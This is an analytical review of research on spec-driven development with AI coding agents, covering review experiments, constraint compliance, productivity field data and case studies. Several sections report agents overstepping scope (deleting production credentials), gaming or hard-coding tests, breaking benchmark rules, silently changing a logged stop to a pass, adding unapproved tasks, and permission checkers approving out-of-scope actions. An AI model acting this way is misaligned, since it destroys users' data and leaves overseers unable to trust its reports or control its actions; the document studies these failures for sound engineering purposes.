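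In *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (InfoQ, 2026), Garg asked whether an approved specification helps people find defects in code that an AI has already written. Models generated two versions of a banking service with transfers, interest, withdrawal limits and account statements. The specification contained business rules, a design, and 20 named invariants, one of which required that a repeated transfer request move the money only once. Inspection of the source code found 11 real departures from the specification in one version and 10 in the other.

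Five reviewers, each with three to ten years of experience, reviewed both services. Each reviewer had the full specification for one service and only the list of public operations for the other, and which service came with the specification varied between reviewers. They worked alone, without running the code, searching the web or using an AI assistant.

| | With specification | Code only |
|---|---|---|
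| Share of real defects found | 0.525 | 0.518 |
| Findings tied to a requirement | 81% | 0% |
| Time | 48.4 minutes | 26.7 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Reviewers found about the same share of defects with or without the specification, but using it added almost 22 minutes to a review. They found about 12 defects an hour without it and 7 with it. Two code-only reviews would take 53 minutes, only slightly longer than one review with the specification. If the two reviewers missed defects independently, together they would find about 77% of them. The real figure would be lower because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult defects, but a team that only wants to find more bugs might do better with a second reviewer than with a specification.

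The 0% follows from the definition of attribution. Garg counted a finding as attributed only if the reviewer tied it to a specific requirement, such as a named invariant. The code-only reviewers had never seen the requirements, so they could not cite one, however well they understood a defect. The 81% shows that reviewers who had the list used it for most of their findings, but the gap between the two figures does not measure a difference in skill or care.

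Attribution can still be valuable. Code-only reviewers repeatedly said they could not tell whether a behaviour was intended, and a finding that cites an approved rule settles that question. A bank may also have to show an auditor which rule a piece of code broke. Garg did not measure how much time attribution saves after the review. For a team with no auditor and easy access to a product manager, it may save only a short conversation.

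Five reviewers are too few to establish much. Garg reports a p-value of 0.043 for both time and attribution, and explains that this is the lowest value the test can give with five pairs. That is true of the approximate test, but the exact test cannot give a value below 0.0625, even if all five reviewers differ in the same direction. Neither result would therefore meet the usual 0.05 threshold under the exact test. The sample could also be too small to detect a moderate improvement in the number of defects found.

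Garg then repeated the design with three AI models as reviewers, for 90 reviews in total. The models found 37.6% of the defects with the specification and 37.7% without it. They tied 67% of their findings to a requirement when they had the specification and 0% when they didn't. The similar detection rates make it unlikely that the specification greatly improves defect-finding for these two services. But all 90 reviews covered the same 21 defects, so they are weak evidence about other software.

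A specification probably helps reviewers most with defects that break a rule nobody could guess from the code. Zietsman's AI reviewers missed a hospital coding rule of this kind. Garg's banking service seems to have had few such rules. An experienced developer knows without a specification that a bank transfer must not create money or run twice.

A specification can also stop reviewers from asking for the wrong changes, a benefit that Garg's measure, defects found, does not capture. In *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), AI reviewers without a fixed specification made 19 to 34 findings per module, and some of the changes they proposed made the software less compatible with the library it was meant to imitate. When reviewers had to tie findings to a frozen specification or to code quality, they made four or five per module, and the 5.5-point loss of compatibility disappeared.

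### Specifying first or thinking first

An agent that writes a specification also spends longer on the problem before it codes. To separate the two effects, Garg had two strong AI assistants write ten kinds of single functions in three ways. The pass rate was 59% when they wrote the code immediately, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they reasoned about edge cases first but wrote no specification. The difference between the last two rates was not significant. On easy tasks, then, thinking first accounts for nearly all of the apparent benefit of a specification. Coding agents now commonly reason before they act, so a developer may already get most of this benefit without asking for a specification.

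Garg also tried the harder task of generating the whole banking service with its 20 invariants. A weak model passed 23.8% both when it wrote only the code and when a single prompt asked for a specification followed by the code. It passed 45% when it wrote the specification in one step and implemented it in a fresh one. A strong model, which already did very well on the task, gained only about two points from writing a specification.

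Garg concludes that how an agent receives a specification matters more than whether one exists, but the evidence is thin. The weak model's result comes from a sample of four, with a p-value of about 0.18, so chance could explain it. Using a separate stage also meant running the model twice, and a second pass might have helped even without a specification. An agent that wrote the code in one step and revised it in the next would have been a fairer comparison.

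Few of the other experiments rule out these explanations either:

| Experiment | Control for extra thinking | Control for extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Garg, single functions | Reasoning without a spec | Partial, since both versions wrote text before the code |
| Garg, banking service | None | None |
| *SpecFirst* | Partial, with reasoning switched on in both versions | None |
| Tian | None | None |
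| Taghavi and Bhavani | None | None, with limits of 40 and 90 minutes |
| Dhuri | None | None |
| Onagh and Nayebi | None for planning before the first prompt | Adjusted for the number and length of prompts |

*SpecFirst* argues that more compute would not have helped its direct agents, because they all stopped on their own, typically after 22 to 177 of the 1,000 turns available. That shows only that a higher turn limit would have made no difference. An agent that stops too early might still improve its program if told to test it again. The $5.85 spent on each spec-first program with GPT-5.5 would also have paid for two direct attempts, with 77 cents left towards choosing between them.

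Dhuri argues more convincingly that content matters, since a longer prompt alone is unlikely to make a model start checking for repeated payment requests. The wording of two tasks already made time zones prominent, and no model made a time-zone error on either, with or without the standing text. Dhuri acknowledges that a neutral text of the same length would have been the proper control.

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) holds more of the process constant. In both versions, a model wrote tests and repaired its code until they passed, so testing and repair alone cannot explain a difference in results. When the model based the tests on a specification, the code was correct 38 percentage points more often for each of three Claude models. The tests based on the specification never rejected correct code, while the other tests rejected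 it 33% of the time.

The most likely explanation for these results is that a specification helps when it contains information the agent would otherwise have to guess. An agent can find some of this information by exploring an existing program, as in *SpecFirst*, for a few dollars. When only a person knows the answer, that person has to spend working time writing it down or correcting the agent's draft. None of these experiments compared a specification that a person had read and approved with the same agent's unapproved draft, so they did not measure the value of the approval itself.

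## Measurements of whether agents keep to the specification

A specification makes software more reliable only if the agent follows it and an independent check compares the result with it. Agents usually follow a clear rule about which files or actions are off limits. They are much less likely to follow every rule in a long list, and some pass a check without doing the work it was meant to verify.

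### Staying within the stated scope

Coding agents sometimes do more than the user asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were junk. Claude Code deleted all five, including the only copy of a production system's credentials.

The researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 tasks, identical except that one stated what the agent was authorised to do. The table gives the share of runs in which Claude Code acted outside the request.

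| Model | Scope stated | Scope block removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

All three differences were statistically significant. With GLM-4.6, Claude Code overstepped on 13 of the 76 tasks without the block and on none with it.

Qu and colleagues chose these tasks by hand and regard the result as an upper limit. In a larger set of 500 tasks that also randomly varied the wording, files and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 fell to 2.6 percentage points and was not statistically significant. If a scope block takes two minutes to write (an invented figure), preventing one overstep takes about 12 minutes of writing at the higher estimate of the effect and 77 at the lower one. Either amount of time is justified to protect a production credential, but not to prevent a stray edit that a reviewer could undo in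 a minute.

The choice of tool had a larger effect than the scope block. On the 500 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with permission checks switched off, and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which takes up a person's time by asking before it continues.

An automatic checker can answer some permission requests instead of a person. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested language models that approve or block an agent's actions. In one run, the checker in OpenAI's Codex approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions when it had only the user's original request. When checkers were also given explicit rules about what the agent was authorized to do, they missed fewer out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones, but the commercial checkers still approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions. The researchers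 took those rules from the benchmark's answers, so a developer's less complete list would probably help less.

### How small failures accumulate

In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave agents 358 tasks from real projects, each with a list of constraints. A constraint might limit changes to one folder, or require the agent to reproduce a bug before fixing it or report the commands it ran. Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, an open-source coding tool, was the best of 19 combinations of model and tool. It met 70.1% of individual constraints, but met every constraint in only 19.0% of tasks.

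Multiplication explains much of the gap. If an agent meets each constraint with probability p, and failures are independent, then:

> chance of meeting all n constraints = pⁿ

The tasks had an average of 7.9 constraints, and 0.701 to the power of 7.9 is about 6%. The actual figure is higher, probably because failures cluster in certain tasks and because some tasks have short lists. The same formula shows how reliable an agent would have to be:

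| Single constraints met | All 8 met | All 20 met |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 12% |
| 95% | 66% | 36% |
| 99% | 92% | 82% |

A longer specification gives the agent more chances to break it. Each extra rule makes checking more important, because the developer can be less confident that the agent followed them all.

The 19.0% figure probably makes agents look worse than they are. A task counts as failed whether the agent leaves a line out of a report or breaks an interface. Five engineers reviewed the constraints for 50 tasks and judged about 6% of the constraints impossible to meet without blocking the task. If such constraints were spread evenly, about four tasks in ten would contain at least one, and even a perfect agent would fail those tasks. Anthropic has also released stronger models since Opus 4.8.

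Across seven models in two tools, agents met 66.6% of constraints on what they could change, 50.1% of those on workflow and 41.0% of those on reporting. They followed rules about the order of two steps 46.7% of the time. "Write the test first" is a rule of this kind, so a team that wants test-first work should check the log to confirm that the agent wrote the test first.

Adding the constraints barely affected how much work the agents completed. The completion rate rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points across 14 combinations and fell by 1.7 points for Opus 4.8. But an agent that ignores a constraint isn't slowed by it, so these figures may understate how much full compliance would reduce productivity.

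### An audit of a gated workflow

Abdo and Brom studied the logs of nine features they had built with their own gated workflow. Four were software, and the rest were books, a research dossier and a research paper.

The coordinating agent checked the files after each block of tasks and flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. A cloud-sync program caused six of the 11 cases. The coordinating agent itself caused three by making changes outside any task, mostly at the authors' request. One occurred when a verification command rebuilt files that its task had not listed, and one when an implementing agent ran a syntax check on its own initiative and left files behind. In these checks, the implementing agents almost always kept to their declared files.

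But the coordinating agent, which wrote that record, was the weak point of the workflow. Abdo and Brom found other undeclared changes that the agent had marked as clean. The rules required it to stop work after every flagged change, but the check stopped work in only four cases, three of them because of the sync program. In another case, the agent logged a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the agent continued to the next block.

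The agent also altered an approved plan. It asked the authors whether to replace the figures in a chapter, took an ambiguous reply as consent, and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them. The coordinating agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes, and the authors later ordered it to undo the result. The plan was nominally external, but only an instruction protected it, which Hartman calls enforcement by persuasion.

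Abdo and Brom cite work by Dhruv and colleagues in which agents exceeded limits that appeared only in the prompt. One agent reached 67 rounds when the limit was 30. Ordinary code enforces such limits more reliably.

The reviewing agent produced 111 reports on 20 documents. Its first reviews found blocking defects in 15 of the documents, most often an unsourced technical claim or an acceptance criterion too subjective to check. Nobody verified these findings, and some may be false alarms. Only five reports were clean, although the agent's instructions described a clean report as the usual answer.

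The reviews used at least 11.7 million tokens, or about 590,000 per document. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, that is roughly $3 per document, much less than the cost of an hour of a developer's time. In the three projects with usable transcripts, three-quarters of the reviewer's tokens were used for repeat reviews that the workflow did not require. Thirty of these repeat reviews followed a report with no blocking defect, and six of the thirty found a blocking defect in the revised document.

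The audit had no control group, so it cannot show whether the declared file lists or the checks kept the implementing agents in bounds. Abdo and Brom also designed the workflow, were its only users, and had Claude Code analyse logs that Claude Code had written.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

In test gaming, an agent makes the tests pass without doing the task. It may weaken a failing test, or write code that gives the right answer only for the test's inputs. For example, code for the password-reset link could reject every link at exactly 12:31 and accept them at any other time.

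To measure whether agents keep to the specification, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed tests to contradict the task description. They told agents to follow the description, so any agent that passed the tests had broken the specification. When one expected answer was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench but only 2.9% of short programming problems.

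The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often GPT-5 gamed the tests. On short problems with contradictory tests, its rate fell from 92% under a loosely worded prompt to 1% under one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the option to hand the problem to a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

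*Truthgate* (Ghosh, November 2026) repeated the short-problem version with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gamed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. Adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions, such as a notice that someone would review the work, reduced gamed tasks from 22 of 60 to between one and eight, without measurably reducing honest successes. The models reported every instance of gaming when Ghosh asked for a final report, but Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it unprompted. Asking for such a report takes very little extra effort.

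A low rate for one model says little about the next. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined apparently successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro and counted those that had broken the benchmark's rules:

| Anthropic model | Broke rules | OpenAI model | Broke rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 24% | GPT-5.1 Codex | 2% |
| Fable 5 | 73% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| Fable 5.1 | 11% | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

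A team that relaxes its checks because one model behaves well would have to test again after every upgrade. Behaviour also varies by task. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Sol never looked for an existing fix in the benchmark's software tasks, yet the model's average cheating rate across ten kinds of task was 72%.

Agents may cheat less in everyday work than in benchmarks that tempt them to. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was expected because the tasks asked for new tests. No agent added a marker to skip a test, and no agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. However, these checks would not detect code written to fit the original tests' inputs.

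### Hidden and read-only tests

Zhong and colleagues also varied the agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost zero, but agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from passing by editing a test, but agents could still write code for particular test inputs.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used visible and hidden tests in 30 large programming tasks. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden ones used several features together, as the specification required. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the program's lines of code.

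Some of the gap was clearly gaming, as when an agent submitted a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as gaming, but an agent that tries honestly and builds features that don't work together produces the same gap. In both cases, a team that relied on the visible tests would badly overestimate the program's quality.

Hiding every test also has drawbacks. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents without access to the tests built too little of the requested software library, while agents with access passed the tests with a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) notes that visible tests from earlier requests protect against regressions and reveal names and conventions that later work depends on.

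A reasonable compromise is to give the agent most tests as read-only files and hold back a few that combine features. The main drawback is the time a team needs to write the hidden tests and to explain a failure without giving away the answer.

### When one model writes the specification, the code and the tests

Hidden tests add little protection if their errors are correlated with the code's, meaning that both tend to contain the same mistakes. Suppose an agent misreads a requirement in 10% of tasks, and an independent tester overlooks one in ten of those errors. Wrong code then gets through in 1% of tasks. If the tester is the same model and always repeats the misreading, wrong code gets through in 10%.

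In Zietsman's aviation example, the planted bug swapped the minimum fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule and approved the code. OpenAI's Codex also missed the bug every time, while Google's Gemini caught it every time. Using a model from another company as the reviewer can therefore catch some shared errors, but all the reviewers missed the hospital coding rule described earlier.

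These experiments used a few bugs that Zietsman chose, and no single model wrote the specification, code and tests for the same task. They show that models can share a blind spot, but not how often this happens in practice.

Agents' tests also use mocks, simple stand-ins for real components, more often. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits to test files added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. An agent that misunderstands a payment service can build that misunderstanding into its mock, and the test will pass.

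If the model wrote the specification as well as the code and tests, all three can agree and still be wrong. Asking for tests in a new conversation, as Konstantinou and colleagues did, keeps the faulty code from influencing them, but the model can still repeat the same mistake. Someone who knows the requirement has to read the specification or supply some of the expected test results.

### A safety specification for a team of agents

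When several agents divide up work, each may assume that another is responsible for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both targets, and the experiment measured which one the agents sacrificed.

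Teams of agents generally sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then had the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work, and share that specification with every coder. In other runs, the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. The table gives the average gain over an ordinary team across five models.

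| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Safety specification | 15 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Both | 32 points |

How much the specification alone helped varied by model. It did not make agents more likely to test the finished program or notice that the program was missing patients, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it only made the coders more cautious in their own parts. Teams with a safety lead tested the whole program more often and tried to fix the problems they found. Reviews by other agents running the same model did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In a second task, a news recommender, the specification and safety lead again worked best together, and each alone helped inconsistently.

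These gains made the program miss its cost target by more, because catching more cases means treating more patients. The manager agent also wrote the safety specification without anyone's approval, so the specification was not external. A person approving it could have noticed that the two targets conflicted and decided which took priority.

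## Field data on delivery time, review time and defects

The experiments so far measured single tasks. In a company, the same few people have to check everything the agents produce, and some defects appear only weeks after release. Field data include both effects but are harder to interpret because teams that use specifications usually differ from other teams in many ways.

### Whether AI saves time once people have checked its work

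METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known trial of AI's effect on working time. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast a 24% speed-up and, as Farrag notes, still believed afterwards that AI had made them faster.

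Farrag attributes the slowdown to the time experienced developers spend verifying AI output. That is plausible, but a difference in total time doesn't show how much of it was spent on verification. The tools date from February to June 2025, so the result is a poor guide to current agents.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second study, which METR began in August 2025. The study covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

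| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and Becker and colleagues consider the data unreliable. The main problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

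Withholding the tasks that AI speeds up most can hide most of the speed-up from a study. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer withholds the long task, the measured saving is 10%.

METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the problem. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR (2026) concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

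Some participants also reported that their code quality, documentation or tests differed depending on whether they could use AI. If they checked AI-assisted work less thoroughly, part of the time saved came from reduced oversight.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives every participant the same task, which avoids task selection, and compares two models instead of comparing AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains a model. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A script's running time is easy to measure, so this task probably needed less human judgement than most product features do. If newer models speed up repairs by a similar factor, the rework saved (R) and the cost of an escaped defect (L) both shrink,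 so a specification can save less.

### Review time as a limit on output

Faster coding increases what a company releases only if its reviewers can keep up. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed about 300 million work events from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that had not.

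| Effect of adoption | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Completed items in the task tracker | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

All the increases in code from agents were statistically significant, while for assistants only the rise in commits was. For agents, the results rule out a rise in completed items of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between the increases in code and in completed items to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. The items had not become bigger, judging by a model's predictions of how long each would take an engineer.

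The comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in similar ways. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams. It benefits when managers think they need such software, but it reviewed the manuscript only for confidential information. The results are also consistent with a 12% gain in output, about half the rise in pull requests, so review may have held back only part of the extra code.

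Where review limits output, a specification has to reduce the total time people spend on a change, not just move that time to an earlier stage. A team with 20 hours a week for checking can release 20 changes if each takes an hour to review. If approving a spec adds half an hour per change, the team can release only 13, unless review and rework become correspondingly shorter. In the experiment InfoQ published, Garg's reviewers took almost 22 minutes longer when they had a specification, so the saving would have to come from fewer rounds of correction.

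MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that found a similar loss between coding and release. AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180%, but developers completed only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. More releases also reached the popular app stores, but there was no corresponding rise in downloads or user reviews, which suggests that some of the extra software was of little use.

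Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports the most dramatic figures. In its 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers, which Farrag cites, merged pull requests rose by 98% and review time by 91%, while delivery across the organisation stayed flat. Daniel Vaughan adds in his blog on OpenAI's Codex that the average pull request grew by 154% and bug counts rose by 9%.

If "review time" means reviewers' working time per pull request, reviewers would have needed 3.8 times as many hours, and few teams have that much time available. Much of the increase in review time is therefore probably time that changes spent waiting for a reviewer. Bugs rose far less than merged changes. If both figures are counts per developer, bugs per merged change fell by 45%.

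By contrast, Faros's 2026 data on 22,000 developers show 54% more bugs per developer and three times as many production incidents per pull request, according to Vaughan. The earlier worked example assumed that better models would lower p0, the chance that, without a spec, a defect reaches users. If Faros's figures are right, p0 has instead risen, which makes preventing defects more valuable. This may be because changes have become larger or reviewers read them less closely. But Faros profits when companies believe they have a problem that its product can measure, and the correlation cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in the same companies.

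DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, also linked AI to less stable releases. Farrag reports that DORA's 2024 study associated a 25% increase in AI adoption with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability and a 3.4% improvement in code quality. That study relied on a survey and predates the wide use of coding agents, so it is weaker evidence about current practice than Chen and Stratton's.

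All these measures count units of varying size. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, points out that features, bugs and stories can be large or small, and defines productivity as value produced divided by money spent. Similarly, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and gains in value in a survey of AI use. By Shore's definition, a spec that stops a team from building an unwanted feature raises productivity, even though the team delivers fewer features and telemetry that counts pull requests would record a loss.

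### Three teams before and after Spec Kit

Farrag studied the use of specifications in ordinary work through a pilot with 14 mid-level and senior engineers on three web projects at one company. For two months the engineers used AI tools with informal tickets, as they had before. For the next two months they used Spec Kit, and every change of medium or high impact needed a spec, a plan and a task list. Each project team also wrote a constitution, a set of principles on matters such as testing user journeys and designing interfaces.

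| Measure | First two months | With Spec Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Median lead time per feature | 8–12 working days | 6–9 working days |
| Late hotfixes (urgent repairs) per sprint | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| Rollbacks to an earlier version per month | 2–4 | 0–1 |
| Changed lines reverted within two weeks | 12–18% | 6–10% |
| Engineers' confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Writing the spec and plan | None | 45–90 minutes per medium feature |

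For a rough calculation, suppose that the specs caused the whole improvement. Suppose also that the teams specified 40 features in the second period, which would take 30 to 60 hours, and that a sprint, a fixed period of work, lasted two weeks. At the midpoints of the ranges, the teams had about ten fewer hotfixes and five fewer rollbacks over the two months, so preventing each hotfix or rollback would have taken two to four hours of spec writing. Most teams would accept that, since an urgent repair often pulls several people away from other work.

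But a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the specs caused the improvement. The AI models may have improved during the four months, as Farrag acknowledges. The features in the second period may have been easier, and by then the engineers knew their projects better. Companies also tend to introduce a new process after a bad period, when incidents would probably have become less frequent anyway. People who know they are trying a new method may take more care for a while. A comparison with similar teams that continued without Spec Kit during the same months would have shown how much of the change to expect from these causes.

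Even if the effect is real, it might come from the written project rules or smaller tasks that the teams received along with the specs. Experiments by Dhuri and by Santos and colleagues suggest that each of these can help by itself, and a company could adopt either without requiring approval of a new spec for every feature.

The fall in lead time may be smaller than reported. Teams commonly measure the lead time for a change from the first commit to release. If the pilot did the same, its figure leaves out the time engineers spent writing the spec and waiting for its approval. Ninety minutes of writing is small next to a saving of two or three days, but a long wait for approval could cancel much of the gain.

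The time spent on writing is the pilot's most useful figure because it does not depend on a comparison with the first period. Farrag cites an unverified claim that Spec Kit cuts the human work on planning documents from about 12 hours to 15 minutes. The pilot's figure is only an approximate range, but it is well above 15 minutes. Senior engineers in the pilot said they spent less effort inspecting code late and more effort defining behaviour early, even when their total effort stayed about the same. By their account, the company benefited from fewer late failures rather than fewer hours of work.

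### Specification quality and defects across repositories

Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, scored the specs, plans and task lists of 114 open-source projects, so their results depend less on the circumstances of one company. They gave each project 0 to 3 points on each of ten qualities, such as whether its requirements were unambiguous, complete and verifiable. They then compared projects that scored 18 or less out of 30 with those that scored 23 or more.

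| Median per project | Lowest scores | Middle scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Commits | 439 | 917.5 | 942 |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

SonarQube, an automatic code checker, counted the bugs and vulnerabilities, so these are suspicious patterns in the code, not failures that users encountered. Bug density was only 5% lower in the best-specified projects than in the worst-specified, a difference that chance could easily explain. Across all the projects, better specs correlated weakly with fewer bugs (−0.18, p = 0.035). The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the direction they predicted. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold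 of 0.05.

The best-specified projects had about half as many vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines as the worst-specified ones, a statistically significant difference. But the middle group had the most, so vulnerabilities did not fall steadily as specifications improved, and the correlation across all projects was not significant. The clearest result was for code complexity, which was 15% lower in the best-specified projects and correlated significantly with specification quality across the whole range.

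The lower share of bug-fix commits may not mean less rework, because a share can also fall when a project makes more commits of other kinds. Multiplying medians gives a rough estimate of 111 fixes for the best-specified projects (11.8% of 942 commits) and 90 for the others (20.4% of 439). The best-specified projects may therefore have made as many fixes as the others, or more. Claudino and colleagues also identified fixes by the opening words of commit messages, such as "fix:" or "hotfix", so the result partly depends on how each team labels its work.

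Another possible explanation is the number of contributors, since a project with a dozen contributors has more people to write careful specs and more people to review code. Claudino and colleagues did not adjust for such differences, and they treat their associations as hypotheses to test. Every project in the sample used specs of some kind, so the study concerns the quality of specs and cannot show whether having a spec is better than having none.

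Agarwal and colleagues have collected data for studying this further, including 5,979 pull requests that touch a specification, from 581 repositories. They list as an open question whether the presence or quality of a spec is associated with smaller pull requests, less review effort or a better chance of acceptance. An answer would need to account for which changes developers choose to specify. If developers write specs mainly for difficult features, the specified changes could have more defects than other changes even if the specs prevented some.

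### What specifications and checking took in single projects

Individual cases give more detail about where the time goes. In late 2025 a developer at Scott Logic, a software consultancy, removed a feature of about 1,000 lines from a hobby app for recording go-kart sessions, then rebuilt the feature with Spec Kit, GitHub Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer compared the result with their usual routine of short prompts, each followed by testing and code review.

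| | Spec Kit, in two increments | Short prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's running time | 57 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Developer's review and testing | About 5.5 hours | 24 minutes |
| Code produced | About 1,000 lines | About 1,000 lines |
| Planning documents | 4,839 lines | None |

The developer spent 5.5 hours on review and testing with Spec Kit, about 14 times as long as with the usual routine. Two of those hours went to reading planning documents, which may not have been necessary, but the other 3.5 hours were still almost nine times as long as the usual routine took. The first Spec Kit version also did not work because a form never loaded its data, a coding error that clearer requirements would not have prevented.

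Spec Kit had little chance to save rework in this trial. The developer had already built the feature once and knew exactly what it should do, so there were almost no misunderstandings for the spec to prevent. The developer also turned off the tool's default preference for TDD, losing any benefit it might have had. The trial is therefore better evidence of how much effort it takes to use Spec Kit and read its output carefully than of how much work the tool can save.

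The extra human time came to about 2.6 hours per increment. If a spec lowered the chance of an escaped defect by eight percentage points, as in the earlier invented example, it would break even when such a defect took about 32 hours to deal with. A defect in a hobby app is unlikely to take that long, but one in a payment system easily could. The result also fits the experiment by Taghavi and Bhavani, in which Spec Kit's planning documents barely improved the code.

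Even with a detailed plan, the work after code generation can also take much longer than the generation itself. The software company OrangeLoops used Spec Kit and Claude Code in early 2026 to build a backend and a first version of a mobile app. The plan contained 195 tasks, and the agent generated the code in about two hours. Testing, debugging, database setup, senior review and stabilisation then took four days. OrangeLoops did not build the same product without a spec, so it is unclear whether the spec shortened or lengthened that later work.

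*One Developer Is All You Need* reports a much more favourable result from an established codebase at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. A single engineer built a digital signature service with four AI agents and a spec-driven workflow. The bank had planned the work for four engineers over six three-week sprints, and the engineer finished all five features in three sprints. The engineer accepted 90% of the agents' code at first review without structural changes. Validation found one defect, an accessibility bug, and none were found after release.

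The bank spent about R$60,000 on staff instead of the planned R$492,000, plus R$5,000 to R$7,000 on AI tools. The size of that saving depends on whether the original plan was realistic. According to *One Developer Is All You Need*, the squad had historically delivered four or five features in four sprints. At that rate, five features would have taken four to five sprints rather than the planned six, and the engineer's three sprints would have reduced the time by 25% to 40% instead of the reported 50%.

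The reported saving in effort is not reliable. The paper measures work in complexity points that an internal AI tool assigns, and reports that effort per point fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2. It calls this a 51% reduction, but those figures give 75%. The project came to 890 points, which would take 1,958 hours at 2.2 hours each, but its nine weeks contain only 1,512 hours, including nights. Elsewhere the paper gives a throughput of 2.2 points per hour, so the units may be reversed.

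All 113 integration tests passed, but this is limited evidence of quality because the bank's release system required every test to pass before a feature could go out. The agents had also generated the tests from the specs, so the tests were not an independent check on the specs. The stronger evidence is that there were no defects after release and that people other than the engineer approved the work, including an accessibility specialist who signed off each feature.

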